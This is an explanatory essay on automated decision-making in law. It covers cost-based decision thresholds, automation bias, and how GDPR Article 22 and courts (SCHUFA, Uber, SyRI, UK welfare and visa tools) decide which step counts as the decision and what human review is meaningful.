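# Automated "decisions" in law and the combination of human and machine judgement

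## What a machine output is and what a decision is

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle, or help settle, what happens to a person, such as whether they receive a benefit, a bank loan or a job interview. Lawyers writing in Counsel, the magazine of the bar of England and Wales, apply the term to processes both with and without human input. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), treats "decision-support algorithms" and "automated decision making" as the same thing. Kazim and Tomlinson observe in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* that many government systems are only partly automated. The software produces a score, a ranking or a recommendation for a person to use. Legislators have nevertheless written many rules about "the decision", so courts and regulators have to work out which step was the decision and who took it. Researchers in medicine,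 economics and computer science have tried to measure whether a person and a machine together judge better than either alone.

When someone claims a welfare benefit, the agency that pays it holds their application and records of older claims, each marked with what officials eventually found. A statistical model trained on the older claims might give the new one a 12% probability of fraud. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the frequencies later observed, about 12 in every 100 claims given that probability are fraudulent. Someone at the agency has already set a threshold, the probability above which claims go to an investigator. An official, who may or may not see the 12% figure, then reads the claimant's file and pays the claim, asks for documents or refuses. A refusal has a legal effect, since the claimant goes without the money and can appeal.

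The 12% is an output, which is whatever a system produces about a case: a score, a class, a ranking, a recommendation or a draft. The payment or refusal is a decision, which is the choice of an action that changes someone's position. Opening an investigation is harder to classify. It is an action that can take up the claimant's time and delay payment, but it does not determine whether the claimant is entitled to the money.

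Human choices shape a model's output before any official reads it. "Fraud" in the output means what it meant to the people who labelled the old case files. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined Smart Check, a welfare model in Amsterdam, and noted that the city had built its training data from past investigations. If caseworkers had been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the model could have learned to do the same.

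### From a probability to an action

To get from 12% to an action, the agency has to settle how bad each possible mistake would be. Call the cost of a wrongful investigation C_FP (a false positive: the agency acts and the claimant was honest) and the cost of a missed fraud C_FN (a false negative). Let p be the probability of fraud. If the agency investigates, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Investigating is the cheaper course when

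(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose a missed fraud is five times as bad as a wrongful investigation, so that the losses are 5 and 1. The threshold for investigating is then 1/6, or 16.7%. At a 12% probability of fraud, the agency leaves the claim alone, because investigating has an expected loss of 0.88, against 0.60 for doing nothing. If the loss from a missed fraud is 10, the threshold falls to 1/11, or 9.1%, and the expected loss from doing nothing rises to 1.20, so the same output leads the agency to investigate. The decision changes when a missed fraud is about 7.3 times as bad as a wrongful investigation (88 divided by 12), and further work on the model would not show whether the agency should set the ratio above or below that.

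*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general form of this rule. Each cost in it is how much more harm the wrong action does than the right one, and only the ratio of the two costs matters. It can therefore be rational to act as if something were true when it probably isn't, as the agency does when it investigates a claim that is 88% likely to be honest.

The costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent purchase costs the bank the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns it 2%. Refusing a genuine purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On those figures, the threshold for refusal is about a 15.5% probability of fraud for a $100 purchase and 3.8% for a $1,000 purchase. At a probability of 12%, the bank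 would therefore approve the $100 purchase and refuse the $1,000 one.

Doctors use the rule in reverse, to infer from a person's threshold how he weighs one error against the other. If a man would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below, then he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that both patients and clinicians can differ on the threshold. Some modellers therefore decline to pick one. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* gives the consequences per 1,000 patients at several thresholds from 5% to 30%, which leaves the choice to the people it affects.

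Public agencies have been less explicit. Applications to Amsterdam's Smart Check that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports. If that score were a calibrated probability of fraud, the cut-off would imply that a wrongful investigation was about 1.3 times as bad as a missed fraud. Risk scores often aren't calibrated probabilities, though, so the ratio may not reflect anyone's view of how bad each error is. Rotterdam officials ranked every benefit recipient in the city by risk score and referred the top 10 percent for investigation, Lighthouse Reports found in a separate inquiry. Under that rule, a recipient's chance of being investigated depends partly on everyone else's scores.

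Some software applies the threshold internally and returns only "high risk" or "low risk". Elkan points out that standard learning methods, built to maximise accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 50%, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. An agency that buys such a system also adopts a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, possibly without anyone having discussed it.

The rule assumes trustworthy probabilities, a choice between two actions, and losses that can be measured on one scale. It also leaves open whose losses count. Claimants bear most of the loss from a wrongful investigation and taxpayers most of the loss from a missed fraud, so an agency can get almost any threshold it likes by giving little weight to one group.

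### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) splits a decision into prediction, which uses known information to estimate the state of the world, and judgement, which is working out what each action would be worth in each state. The model leaves the judgement undone. A bank that knew whether a transaction was genuine would know whether to approve it. A bank that is unsure also has to know how much it loses by turning away a good customer and by letting a fraud through, and judgement is the time-consuming effort of finding that out. In the paper's second example, a machine might give a 66.6% chance that a mass in a liver scan is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it isn't real. Whether to operate still depends on what an invasive examination is worth in each of those three states. The paper leaves open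 whether the best person to judge that is a radiologist or someone further along the chain.

In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's 2019 model, prediction and human judgement are complements, each raising the value of the other, as long as judgement isn't too difficult. Their companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), finds that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers it to others. It also finds that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved the result. The 2019 model assumes that only people can exercise judgement, based on what the technology could do at the time. I think the division of labour in any such model would survive without this assumption, because even if software could estimate how much harm errors would do, somebody would still have to adopt the estimate as the agency's policy.

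Judgement in the ordinary sense is wider: an official weighs an output against other facts, values and the costs of error in order to reach a decision. Some of that is prediction in the economists' sense. For example, an official who has read a landlord's letter that the model did not have knows more about whether the claim is honest. The rest is valuation, such as deciding how much it matters if a claimant who may have no savings waits another week.

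*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) draws a similar distinction, making the modeller responsible for a sound prediction and the decision-maker responsible for what follows from it. Its example is a bank that earns α if a borrower repays, loses β if the borrower defaults, and could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere. The bank should lend when the probability of repayment exceeds (β + γ) / (α + β). When γ is zero, this is the same as the fraud rule, where the loss on a bad loan is the cost of wrongful action and the forgone profit is the cost of a missed case. If α is 10 and β is 90, the bank needs a 90% chance of repayment. If it could earn 5 from another investment, it needs 95%, so it refuses some applicants it would otherwise have accepted, although nothing about them has changed.

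Scantamburlo and colleagues add that the two steps are judged by different standards. A prediction is accurate or inaccurate depending on whether the borrower repays, but a decision has no such ground truth and is assessed by its purpose and consequences. This matters for any claim that a machine "decides better" than an official, because researchers can usually measure only whether it predicts better.

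### Two uses of the word "decision"

Writers disagree about what "decision" refers to. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses it for the output of a computational procedure, both in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a study for the Council of Europe, and in a later journal article, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020). On this definition, the software has decided as soon as it returns 12%. Scantamburlo and colleagues use the word for the action, and hold that a prediction has an impact only through a policy or decision rule. On their definition, nobody has decided anything about the claim at that point.

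Zuiderveen Borgesius calls the software's output a "decision" because he is writing about discrimination, and he argues that many of the risks are similar whether the output takes effect automatically or a person decides what to do with it. He acknowledges that some legal rules distinguish the two situations. His usage becomes a problem when an official disagrees with the software, because there are then two "decisions" about one claim, and only one determines whether the claimant gets paid.

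How close a machine's output is to a decision depends on what the software does. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three kinds of automation. Programmers may translate an existing rule into code, such as the rule for who is eligible for a benefit. They may train a model to imitate past human judgements, such as teachers' grades for essays. Or they may train it to predict an outcome of interest and base decisions on the prediction, which the chapter calls predictive optimization. The output of an eligibility program can be very close to a finished decision, needing little more than an official's signature. If a model instead predicts a 12% probability of fraud, someone still has to make almost all of the decision about how to respond.

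### The person between output and action

An official who consults the 12% and then formally makes the decision is using decision support. Data protection law has a separate category, solely automated decisions, for those an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement. The best-known rule about them is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result.

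A person overrides an output or recommendation by departing from it. Automation bias is following a wrong output because a machine produced it. Kazim and Tomlinson describe the bias more broadly, as trusting computers too much, to the point where decision-makers partly give up their discretion. Agreement with the software is not enough to establish automation bias, since an official who accepts a correct output may have checked the file and found nothing wrong.

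Complementarity means that person and machine together are more accurate than either alone. Some authors call this synergy. Augmentation means only that the person does better with the machine than without it, even if the machine alone would do better still. If officials classify 70% of cases correctly, the model 80% and the two together 75%, the model has augmented the officials, but it would have been more accurate alone. Deferral is a rule by which the system handles some cases and passes the rest to a person.

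### Advice as a description and as an excuse

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system similar to the example of the 12% claim. People who apply for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and DWP provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the system from December 2025, describes a model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. DWP sends high-risk requests, mixed with requests from a control group, to an employee who approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the model referred the request. On this basis, DWP states that there is no automated decision making.

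The department's account seems fair for refusals. Foxglove, a campaign group that spent three years extracting information about a DWP benefits algorithm, concluded in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that it could not prove the algorithm made any decisions about claim status. A legal test that depends on who or what decided fits such a system badly. Treating the official as the decider ignores the model's influence on whose request gets a second look, while treating the model as the decider means that a claimant contesting a refusal must challenge a score the official never saw. Most systems supply one input among several, and a rule that assumes a single decider has no obvious place for them. Approvals complicate the department's account further, because the same record mentions requests that are "approved automatically". Those claimants' positions change too,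 apparently without an employee making a choice in the individual case.

An organisation can also use the distinction to escape rules that ought to bind it, by putting an employee at the end of the process and calling everything before that advice. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites Wagner and colleagues, who found that people often rubber-stamp what the software has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. He adds that some may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. CNIL says these arrangements work only if the person can fully assess the output. If the person cannot, the output settles the case in practice, even though it is formally only advice.

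Even a conscientious official cannot undo some effects of a machine's output, because they occur before the official decides. The department's own fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although officials rejected the referred requests at equivalent rates. The model also referred some age groups at a higher rate, and a smaller share of those referrals were correct. People whom the model flagged and officials then approved waited a median of one day longer for their money. That delay is a small harm, and the department has said that it will retrain the model. But the human review that it calls the "ultimate safeguard" protects claimants against wrongful refusal, not against unequal selection for review. Asked about bias, a spokesperson said that the tool "does not replace human judgement",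 according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, but this reply does not address the unequal selection.

Dutch authorities have described their systems in similar terms. Amsterdam presented Smart Check, piloted from April to August 2023, as support for employees who determine whether an application needs investigation, according to openresearch.amsterdam. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, another municipal model is used only to select benefit recipients for an interview, and an employee assesses their entitlement. Both descriptions can be accurate about entitlement and still leave out how much the selection matters to the people selected.

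The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person should not serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions (EDPS 2025). It also tells readers to question the assumption that human supervision rules out automated decision-making. The textbook chapter on legitimacy describes the opposite evasion, in which software spreads responsibility so widely that nobody seems to have made the decision. In the case of the 12% claim, blaming either the computer or the official hides the person who chose between a threshold of 16.7% and one of 9.1%. That person had more influence over how many honest claimants face an investigator than any official who reads a single file.

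## Which step the law treats as the decision

In the benefit claim with the 12% score, a rule about automated decisions could apply to the calculation of the score, the referral to an investigator, or the official's refusal. Legislators in Europe have restricted automated decisions since the 1970s but have not said how to choose between such steps.

### From French law to Article 22

Under France's data protection act of 1978, a court could not use automated processing that profiled a person as a basis for a decision assessing that person's conduct. Public authorities and private organisations could use such processing for such decisions, but not as the only basis.

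The European Commission took up the idea when it drafted a data protection directive. In a 1992 commentary, quoted by Davis and Schwemer (2023) in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, the Commission warned that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. Yet Article 15 of the directive, which the EU adopted in 1995, covered only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by involving a person. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) calls Article 15 a "dead letter". Its text, which predates the first ruling on Article 22 of the GDPR, the successor to Article 15, predicts that Article 22 will also see little use because so much automation supplements human judgement.

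That successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, such as profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

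Lawyers disagreed for years over whether Article 22 bans these decisions or gives people a right that they have to invoke. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, points out that requiring people to object would most burden those least able to do so. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled the matter in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, when it held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and that nobody has to invoke it.

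The prohibition applies only when three elements are present. The first is a decision, which the GDPR does not define. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave takes it to mean adopting an attitude or stance towards a person, as distinct from the stages that prepare or support it. The second is that the decision rests solely on automated processing, which regulators read as processing without meaningful human involvement. The third is that the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. According to the regulators' guidelines, a legal effect is a change in someone's rights or legal status, such as the loss of a benefit or a refusal of entry to a country. An effect is similarly significant if, for example, it could seriously alter a person's circumstances or choices, or exclude them from something.

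Favourable decisions can count too. The parallel EU rule for police and other law enforcement bodies covers only "adverse" legal effects, but Article 22 does not include that word. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, agrees with other scholars that Article 22 therefore covers favourable decisions. On that reading, it would cover automatic approvals such as those DWP gives for Universal Credit advances. The UK, however, has replaced Article 22 with its own Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records.

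### Processes with several stages

The three elements are fairly easy to apply when a computer refuses a loan application and no one looks at it. But most organisations reach their decisions in stages, and *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) identifies five complications that result. An imaginary company with 1,000 job applicants can illustrate all five.

An organisation can give most cases adequate human attention and still decide others automatically. Suppose the company's software rejects the 100 applicants with the lowest scores, and recruiters read the other 900 applications carefully. People have examined 90% of the applications, but nobody has examined the 100 that the software rejected.

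It can also be unclear which step is the decision. If software scores every applicant, a recruiter draws up a shortlist from the scores and a manager hires from the shortlist, any of the three steps might be the decision that ended a low-scoring applicant's chances. In *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells online services to map their workflows and identify where they involve decision-making. Such a map would show the three hiring steps, but the company would still need a criterion for determining which one counts as the decision.

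A step may have a significant effect on only some of the people who go through it. The software rejected 100 of the 1,000 applicants and passed on the other 900, but it could have rejected any of them. Article 22 covers all 1,000 if potential effects count, and only the 100 if the effect must be actual. In the second case, the company cannot know whom Article 22 covers when it collects the applications, which is when it has to tell people about automated decisions.

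Early automation can also rule out outcomes before a person becomes involved. If the recruiter sees only the 50 highest-ranked applicants, she can judge those 50 for herself, but she can't hire the person ranked 400th, however suitable.

Focusing on the last step can distract from earlier steps that influence the outcome without ruling any outcome out. Suppose software estimates the lowest salary each applicant would accept and shows the estimate to the manager who makes the offers. The manager is free to offer more, so the offer looks like a human decision. The estimate therefore attracts little scrutiny, though it may cost the applicant thousands. Hildebrandt's review of the article for Jotwell (2022) gives a similar case, in which estimates of people's willingness to pay inform human decisions about insurance, housing and credit.

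Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic situations. Solving one problem can also expose another. If a regulator treats the company's ranking as the decision, the 950 applicants the recruiter never saw gain protection, but the regulator must then work out whether the ranking also significantly affected the 50 she did see.

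### Tools that leave the refusal to an official

From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that put applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. The level affected how closely officials scrutinised an application. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove challenged the tool in 2020 as discriminatory and opaque. The Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In August 2020, before the case was heard, it agreed to stop using the tool, so no court ruled on that defence.

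The defence may well have been right about who refused the visas, but Palmiotto reports that officials were more likely to refuse applicants of certain nationalities and took longer over their applications. Differences in eligibility might explain some of that, but unequal scrutiny alone can produce a gap in refusal rates. Suppose 10% of the applications in each of two groups contain a ground for refusal. If officials scrutinise one group closely and find 90% of those grounds, but scrutinise the other lightly and find 50%, they will refuse 9% of the first group and 5% of the second. Every refusal could be correct, and the allocation of scrutiny would still have made the first group almost twice as likely to be refused.

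The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. By Palmiotto's account, a risk assessment that took account of race led to accusations against families receiving the benefit. Thousands of them fell into debt, and the authorities took more than 1,000 children into care. The government resigned in 2021, and she writes that it publicly called its algorithm "institutionally racist". The system did not take the final decisions here either. Officials had to pursue the families and demand the money, so the software doesn't explain all of the harm. But a law that covered only decisions made without human involvement could easily have left out the software's role.

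Palmiotto's own study concerns migration and asylum. It draws on Derya Ozkul's survey of new technology in European migration systems, which used interviews, freedom of information requests and questionnaires to parliaments. The only fully automated decisions Palmiotto identifies are favourable. Norway's immigration directorate, for example, automatically approves some residence and citizenship applications and sends the rest to a caseworker. Similarly, the EU's travel authorisation system, ETIAS, automatically issues an authorisation if a check against databases and risk profiles finds no match. Otherwise, an official decides.

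Officials make the final decision when they use most of the other tools, so Palmiotto reads Article 22 as not covering them. The EU's AI Act covers some of them, but she thinks its test is uncertain because it depends on whether a system "materially" influences a decision. She proposes classifying the tools by the purpose of their output.

She calls it automated triage when software organises an authority's own workload. By March 2023, the post-Brexit scheme that lets European residents stay in the UK had received more than 7.2 million applications. The Home Office used software to assign each application to a caseworker with suitable skills, and more complex cases went to more senior officers.

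Automated suspicion leads officials to investigate someone. Since 2019, Home Office software has given couples who want to marry a red or green rating based on the risk that the marriage is a sham. The age difference between partners is one factor. A high-risk rating could lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to 70 days. Some officials raided homes to check whether couples shared a bed. Palmiotto holds that the rating is not an Article 22 decision, because an official chooses whether to act on it.

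Automated evidence helps prove a fact. The German immigration authority runs recordings of asylum seekers through dialect software and puts the result, such as a 60% probability of Levantine Arabic and 20% of Gulf Arabic, in the file. In the UK, the Home Office relied on voice recognition to accuse tens of thousands of students of cheating in an English test. It cancelled visas and deported some students, and audits later showed the system was full of errors.

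The classification is useful in practice because each category brings in law other than Article 22. The CJEU has ruled three times on automated screening of air passengers or communications data without considering whether the screening was an automated decision. It required the screening criteria to be reliable, specific and non-discriminatory, and required a person to re-examine any match before the authorities take a measure against someone. Where an output serves as evidence, the person it concerns has a right to know of it and respond. Unlawfully obtained evidence can also invalidate a decision. In one case before Germany's Federal Administrative Court, a refusal of asylum was overturned because it relied on phone data that the authorities had collected illegally.

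The boundaries between the categories aren't firm, because they depend on how officials use an output. Palmiotto gives visa streaming as an example of triage, but the extra scrutiny it triggered looks more like suspicion. She also notes that a risk rating could serve as evidence that an applicant is a threat to public security.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks and other businesses with credit scores. A score is the probability that someone will do something, such as repay a loan, and SCHUFA calculates it from how people with similar characteristics have behaved. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman identified in the judgment as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and delete entries she believed were wrong.

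SCHUFA told OQ her score, which was 85.96% according to *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot's commentary on Verfassungsblog. The company outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts. Hesse's data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

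On the first of the three elements, the CJEU held that a score can be a decision, because the GDPR does not define the word and the preamble extends it to "a measure" that significantly affects someone. The second element was not in dispute, since software had calculated the score from personal data. What a bank employee did afterwards could not change this, because the Court was examining how SCHUFA produced the score, not how the bank handled the application.

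The bank's conduct mattered for the third element, the effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that the score at the very least affected the applicant significantly. A credit agency therefore takes an automated decision when it produces a score and the lender "draws strongly" on it, so that the score plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit.

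The CJEU supported this by considering what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ information about the logic behind her score, because the duty the court was considering applies to those who take automated decisions. The bank might have such a duty but could not fulfil it, since a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates scores. OQ would have a formal right to the information but could not get it from either of them. The score would also not have to fall within an exception, although it had largely settled the outcome.

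The ruling makes scores with this degree of influence unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. It did not directly require SCHUFA to stop scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's statute on credit scoring was sufficient authorisation, because the statute regulates the use of scores and not their production.

### What the ruling leaves unsettled

The ruling closes a loophole of the kind the Home Office relied on. A company that supplies a decisive score can no longer escape Article 22 merely because someone else sends the refusal. But whether the score counts as a decision now depends on how its buyer uses it. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score of 85.96% to two banks. One automatically rejects everyone below 90%, and the other treats the score as one factor among many. SCHUFA has taken a decision only in the first case, although it did the same thing in both.

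Genicot thinks this will be hard to apply. A credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it can't know how every future customer will use the score, since landlords, employers and insurers may use it as well as banks. He suggests treating all credit agency scores as decisions and points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, however they will be used. His suggestion would solve the timing problem, but Article 22 would then prohibit even scores that no lender relies on much, unless an exception applied. A duty to disclose every score, without a ban on producing them, would be a more limited way to give applicants the same information.

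It is also hard to prove that a score was decisive. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, notes that the judgment leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could show this in practice. "In almost all cases" describes how often a low score and a refusal occur together, not how many refusals the score causes. Suppose a bank refuses 96 out of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of those 96 anyway because their incomes were too low, the score changed six outcomes. If they would have refused only 30, it changed 66. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, and a rejected applicant has no way of telling which is true.

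Commentators also disagree about what the ruling means for an employee who has real power to depart from the score. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) reads it as covering a score that decisively shapes the outcome even when the employee has substantive authority. Palmiotto regards SCHUFA as clear-cut because the bank had no real discretion on the facts, and she expects the "determining role" test to be harder to apply elsewhere. The wording of the judgment fits the first reading better, since the Court considered how banks act on low scores and did not examine what their employees were allowed to do. However, the Wiesbaden court had already answered the hardest factual question, so SCHUFA is weak authority for a case in which officials regularly depart from the output.

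### A broader meaning of "decision"

Davis and Schwemer wrote shortly before the judgment and argued for a wider rule, under which a recommendation or other measure counts as a decision if it leads to a particular result for an individual. Their example is LEGALESE, a tool that finds similar past cases for, say, an official deciding whether to grant someone a welfare benefit. They rely on the reference to "a measure" in the GDPR's preamble and on the purpose of Article 22. They argue that it would be absurd if an organisation could avoid the rule by including a person whose involvement makes no practical difference.

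Davis and Schwemer argue that a decision with human input stays outside Article 22, but that software alone may have made an earlier decision, such as a score or ranking. They say a court should then consider how much that earlier step affected the person. This is their reply to the objection that a broad reading makes the word "solely" redundant, because it seems to cover decisions with human involvement, which the legislator excluded. They also see an advantage in not having to assess whether the later human involvement was "meaningful".

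Their reply keeps the word "solely" in the rule, but almost any output would satisfy it, because software calculates nearly every score, ranking or search result without human help. The requirement of a significant effect would then have to separate a credit score that leads to someone being refused a loan from a list of old cases that an official reads and sets aside. Bygrave's distinction between a decision and the stages that support it could exclude the list earlier, and Wiedemann (2022), in *Profiling and (automated) decision-making under the GDPR*, likewise analyses profiling and decision-making as two steps. The CJEU identified the weakness of a strict separation, which is that a bank can make a supporting stage decisive by always following its result.

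The CJEU accepted part of the broad reading, holding that an intermediate output can be a decision, but it tied this conclusion to a score on which the lender draws strongly. For LEGALESE, the two approaches may often give the same answer. An official who copies the result of the most similar old case has let the tool determine the outcome, while one who reads ten old cases and then weighs the claimant's circumstances probably has not. Both approaches require finding out how officials actually use the tool.

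### How courts have located the decision

National courts had faced the problem before SCHUFA. In 2020, the district court in The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to detect welfare fraud. Campaigners argued that submitting a risk report about someone was an automated decision. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court held that a report had a significant effect on the person but no legal effect. The court declined to rule on whether a report met the definition in Article 22, and counted the report's effect as a factor in assessing the right to private life. The court found that the legislation violated that right, so the claimants won.

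The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in April 2023, in cases about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes that the court classed as automated decisions: assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. The list includes both the fraud score, which Palmiotto might call automated suspicion, and the deactivation that could follow it.

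German courts have since applied the "determining role" test to SCHUFA and similar companies, with varying results. The regional court in Bamberg found in March 2025 that the test was met, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. The court inferred the score's role from the commercial use of scores and from letters written by banks, and it accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal. If other courts allow that kind of inference, claimants will not need access to a bank's internal records.

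Claimants in other Bavarian cases were less successful. In April, LG München II (2025), a regional court, dismissed a claim and held that an agency need not explain its scoring logic if there is no Article 22 decision. In another case, published by Gesetze Bayern, the state's law database, the court dismissed the claim and rejected conjecture and poorly documented harm as a basis for it. In July, the appeal court OLG München (2025) indicated that the GDPR requires interests to be balanced in each case, rather than a general ban on scoring. In September, another panel of OLG München indicated that a claimant who wants to stop an agency from using particular personal characteristics must substantiate a specific breach, including which data the agency actually used. That may be hard if the agency keeps its method secret.

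Other courts have ordered the agencies to disclose more. The regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, 2025) required an agency to explain which data had influenced a score and how heavily each counted. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Wiesbaden court ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA had failed to explain a score of 85.96% properly. The court and the figure are the same as in OQ's case, so this ruling appears to have ended her dispute at first instance, seven years after her complaint. In February 2025, the CJEU had ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal to explain automated decisions. That ruling did not change the "draws strongly" test.

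None of these credit cases settles how the law should treat many small automated steps that add up. Mike proposes that courts consider such steps together if their combined effect on someone's livelihood, credit or benefits is significant. He would treat not being selected on one occasion as too minor to count, unlike a change in someone's standing within a system that affects their later opportunities. For example, a driver whose rating falls may receive fewer rides for months, which is more serious than losing one fare. On this test, a one-day delay like the one DWP's model caused would probably fall outside Article 22, but a flag that stayed on the claimant's record and made further checks more likely might fall within it.

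## How much human involvement stops a decision being automated

In OQ's case, nobody disputed that software alone had calculated her score. But most organisations can name an employee who saw a case before anything happened to the person concerned, and they argue that the decision was therefore not based "solely" on automated processing. If "solely" were read literally, this argument would nearly always succeed, because even an employee who clicks "confirm" 400 times a day takes part in each decision.

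European data protection regulators rejected the literal reading in joint guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and an employee who routinely applies a computer's profile without any real influence on the result doesn't count as human involvement. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

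At the benefits agency, an official lacks authority if only her manager can release a claim that the model has flagged. She lacks competence if nobody has taught her what the model's probability means or what the benefit rules require. She can't consider all the relevant data if her screen shows the flag but not the landlord's letter. Even with all three, her review is a token gesture if she accepts each recommendation after five seconds. The agency can prove her authority and competence with a job description and a training record, but to prove that her review is more than a gesture, it needs evidence of how she handles cases. Her review still counts if she reads every file and finds the model right every time.

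The timing of human involvement also matters. Human review before a decision takes effect can stop it counting as automated, but a chance to appeal afterwards can't, because it is one of the safeguards that an organisation owes people when it relies on an exception to Article 22.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam courts have examined human review most closely in claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed. In an early case in 2021, a court ordered Uber to restore the accounts of drivers in the UK within a week. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court treated the dismissals as decisions based solely on automated processing. But Uber had not defended the claim, so the judgment doesn't show what a company would have to prove.

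Uber did defend a separate claim by four drivers whom it had accused of fraud. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team in Kraków then had to confirm or rule out fraud, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances first. Uber said that it investigated every case manually.

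On paper, this looks like meaningful involvement because two people had to look at each case and were instructed to look beyond the software's findings. The court of first instance accepted the argument, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that part of the decision in April 2023, as the barristers at Fountain Court Chambers note.

For three of the four drivers, the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome. It saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had used a conversation with a blocked driver to decide whether to close the account. Uber had therefore not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

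The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court thought it made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

Contact with the driver deserves weight because it can bring out facts missing from the trip data. Suppose the software flags a driver for taking a long route, and he took it because the police had closed a road. A reviewer who sees only the trip data can check the software's arithmetic but can't learn about the closure, which an interview might reveal. However, an interview is weak evidence that the interviewer had authority over the decision. An employee can listen to a driver and still have no power to keep the account open. According to BDK Advokati, the interview was enough without proof of what the interviewer could have changed.

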